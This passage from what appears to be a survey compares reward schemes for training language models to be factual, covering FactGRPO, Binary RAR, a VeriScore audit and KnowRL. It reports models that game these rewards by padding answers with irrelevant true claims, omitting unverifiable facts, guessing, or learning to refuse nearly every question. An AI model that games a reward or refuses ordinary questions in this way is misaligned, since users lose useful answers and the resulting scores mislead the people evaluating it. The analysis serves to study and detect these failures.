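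Longer training might have produced either the padding or the published gains. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original paper, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Its precision in biographies fell slightly in the run shown in the table and rose by 1.1 points in the earlier run without the relevance term, compared with a rise of 21.2 points in the original paper. The researchers trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. The study gives good reason to doubt that the published gains are easy to achieve, but it doesn't refute them.

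Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) did include Binary RAR in a separate comparison, *Only Say What You Know*. They trained five models with each of the two rewards, Binary RAR and VeriScore, and this time the VeriScore reward included relevance and detail terms. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Generator | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
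|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards produced scores within a point of each other on every model, although they treat silence in opposite ways. Neither helped the smaller Qwen models much. The Llama models gained more, but mainly by stating more supported facts. Under Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.6%, while its coverage score rose from 67.7 to 81.0.

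This conflicts with the original results for Binary RAR. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Luo and colleagues tested the same model on biographies and found that the share of unsupported claims rose from 69.3% to 70.4%. The two groups used different training questions and different checkers, and either difference could have affected the results. Luo and colleagues were also using these rewards as baselines for their own method, which teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave unreliable steps out of the answer. That method raised Qwen3-8B's average precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but reduced coverage. Until a third group repeats the comparison, it would be unwise to expect the large gain from Binary RAR or to assume that one of the two rules is clearly better.

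### How good was the verifier?

The case against treating unsupported claims as wrong depends partly on how often the verifier rejects good claims. To check this, two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labeled 300 claims using only the retrieved evidence, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of the claims.

Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so the evidence supported about a third of the claims it rejected. These percentages are shares of VeriScore's verdicts and must be converted before they can be compared with a judge's error rates. In biographies by the original model, VeriScore accepted about 43% of claims. If the audit's percentages apply there, it rightly accepted 42% of all claims (0.43 × 0.97) and wrongly rejected 20% (0.57 × 0.35). The false rejection rate is then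 20/62, or about 32%, and the false acceptance rate is about 3%. These estimates are rough because the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims and excluded those on which the annotators disagreed.

VeriScore is therefore stricter than its own evidence warrants. It is probably even stricter relative to the truth, because some true claims have no evidence that a search could find.

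Changing the evidence had a larger effect on the score than any of the training methods. Checking the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about twenty points for every generator that wrote at length. The original model fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

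Such a change would alter what a generator learns if the reward treats unsupported claims as wrong. A generator trained against Wikipedia would have an incentive to drop more than half of the claims that a web search would confirm. Nobody ran that experiment, but the incentive follows from the reward formula. A reward that penalizes only contradicted claims should be less sensitive to gaps in the collection, but it would be just as vulnerable to stored pages that are wrong or out of date.

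### When declining pays too well

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a generator learns depends heavily on the reward for refusing to answer. It gave +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also gave up to 1 point for the share of facts in the generator's written reasoning that a knowledge base supported, and 1 point for correct formatting.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the main part of the reward averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. Declining earns 1, so the generator should answer only if *p* > 2/3. If rewards are rescaled so that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, declining earns 2/3. By the formula in the previous section, a judge that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 30% of right ones would then raise the threshold to 0.94. If an attempt earns *f* more points for supported reasoning than a refusal does,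 the threshold without judge errors falls from 2/3 to (2 − *f*)/3.

A 7-billion-parameter model that rarely knows the answer should therefore decline nearly everything on SimpleQA. In Ren and colleagues' own test of 300 questions, training raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7% and cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%, while the number of right answers stayed at five. The generator improved by learning to decline some questions it would have got wrong, but it didn't get better at answering.

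Most of that change came from the reward for declining rather than from checking facts. Without the points for supported reasoning, wrong answers still fell to 60.7%. When the researchers gave refusals −1, the same as wrong answers, the threshold dropped to zero. Refusals rose early in training and then fell as the generator learned to guess. It ended with 78.7% wrong answers. On a Chinese version of the test, wrong answers rose from 68.3% before training to 84.3% after.

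Amatya and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they retrained KnowRL. In four of their five runs, the model ended up refusing almost constantly. The "cold start" in the table is a stage of training on example answers before reinforcement learning begins.

| Run | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, learning rate from the paper | 0.2% | 0.2% |
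| No cold start, learning rate from the paper | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| The same, with a fault in the fact-checking repaired | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, learning rate ten times higher | 65.2% | 100% |
| Cold start, learning rate ten times higher | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The higher learning rate comes from the code that Ren and colleagues released. The researchers trace the collapses to the learning rate and the missing cold start, but the threshold explains why the runs moved towards refusal. GRPO can reward declining only if some answer in the group declines. With refusals at 0.2%, about 2% of groups of eight would contain one, compared with 45% at 7.2%. The stable run may not have collapsed because the generator declined too rarely to learn that declining earned a higher reward. If so, the cold start left the incentive to decline in place.

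Accuracy on attempted questions, the usual score, rose after training even though the model gave fewer right answers. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model answered 449 and got 9 right (2.0%), while the trained model that Ren and colleagues released answered 35 and got 2 right (5.7%).

### Distortions and their warning signs

A designer can detect most of these distortions by tracking a second measure that the reward doesn't include. The table marks conclusions that are inferred rather than observed in training.

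| Reward policy | Distortion | Warning sign | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims, with no relevance term | True statements that don't answer the question | Precision rises while a separate judge prefers the answers less often | Moderate: two groups saw quality fall, but Amatya and colleagues' short runs showed no increase in padding |
| Any reward that treats unsupported claims as wrong | Leaves out true facts that the collection can't confirm | Claims on obscure subjects disappear, or scores change sharply with another collection | Inferred from the formula, the audit and the Wikipedia test |
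| Whole answer fails if anything contradicts the documents | Very short answers when the penalty for drifting is weak | Correct claims per answer fall along with false ones | Limited: one group's test; Luo and colleagues saw coverage rise in the Llama models |
| Share of claims that nothing contradicts | True but less relevant statements | Answers score well but stray from the request | Limited: one group's test |
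| Contradiction with stored pages that are out of date | Returns to the old fact, or stops mentioning the matter | Failures cluster on recent changes | Inferred: no training experiment isolated these cases |
| General quality score | More detail and slightly more false claims | Ratings rise while a fact-checker finds no improvement | Limited: one group, two models, small increases |
| +2 right, +1 declined, −1 wrong | Declines nearly everything | Accuracy on attempted questions rises while the number of right answers falls | Strong for the incentive, which follows from the arithmetic; moderate for the collapse, which also depended on the training set-up |
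| Declining earns the same as a wrong answer | Guesses | Refusals fall while wrong answers rise | Moderate: the arithmetic predicts it, and one experiment found it |
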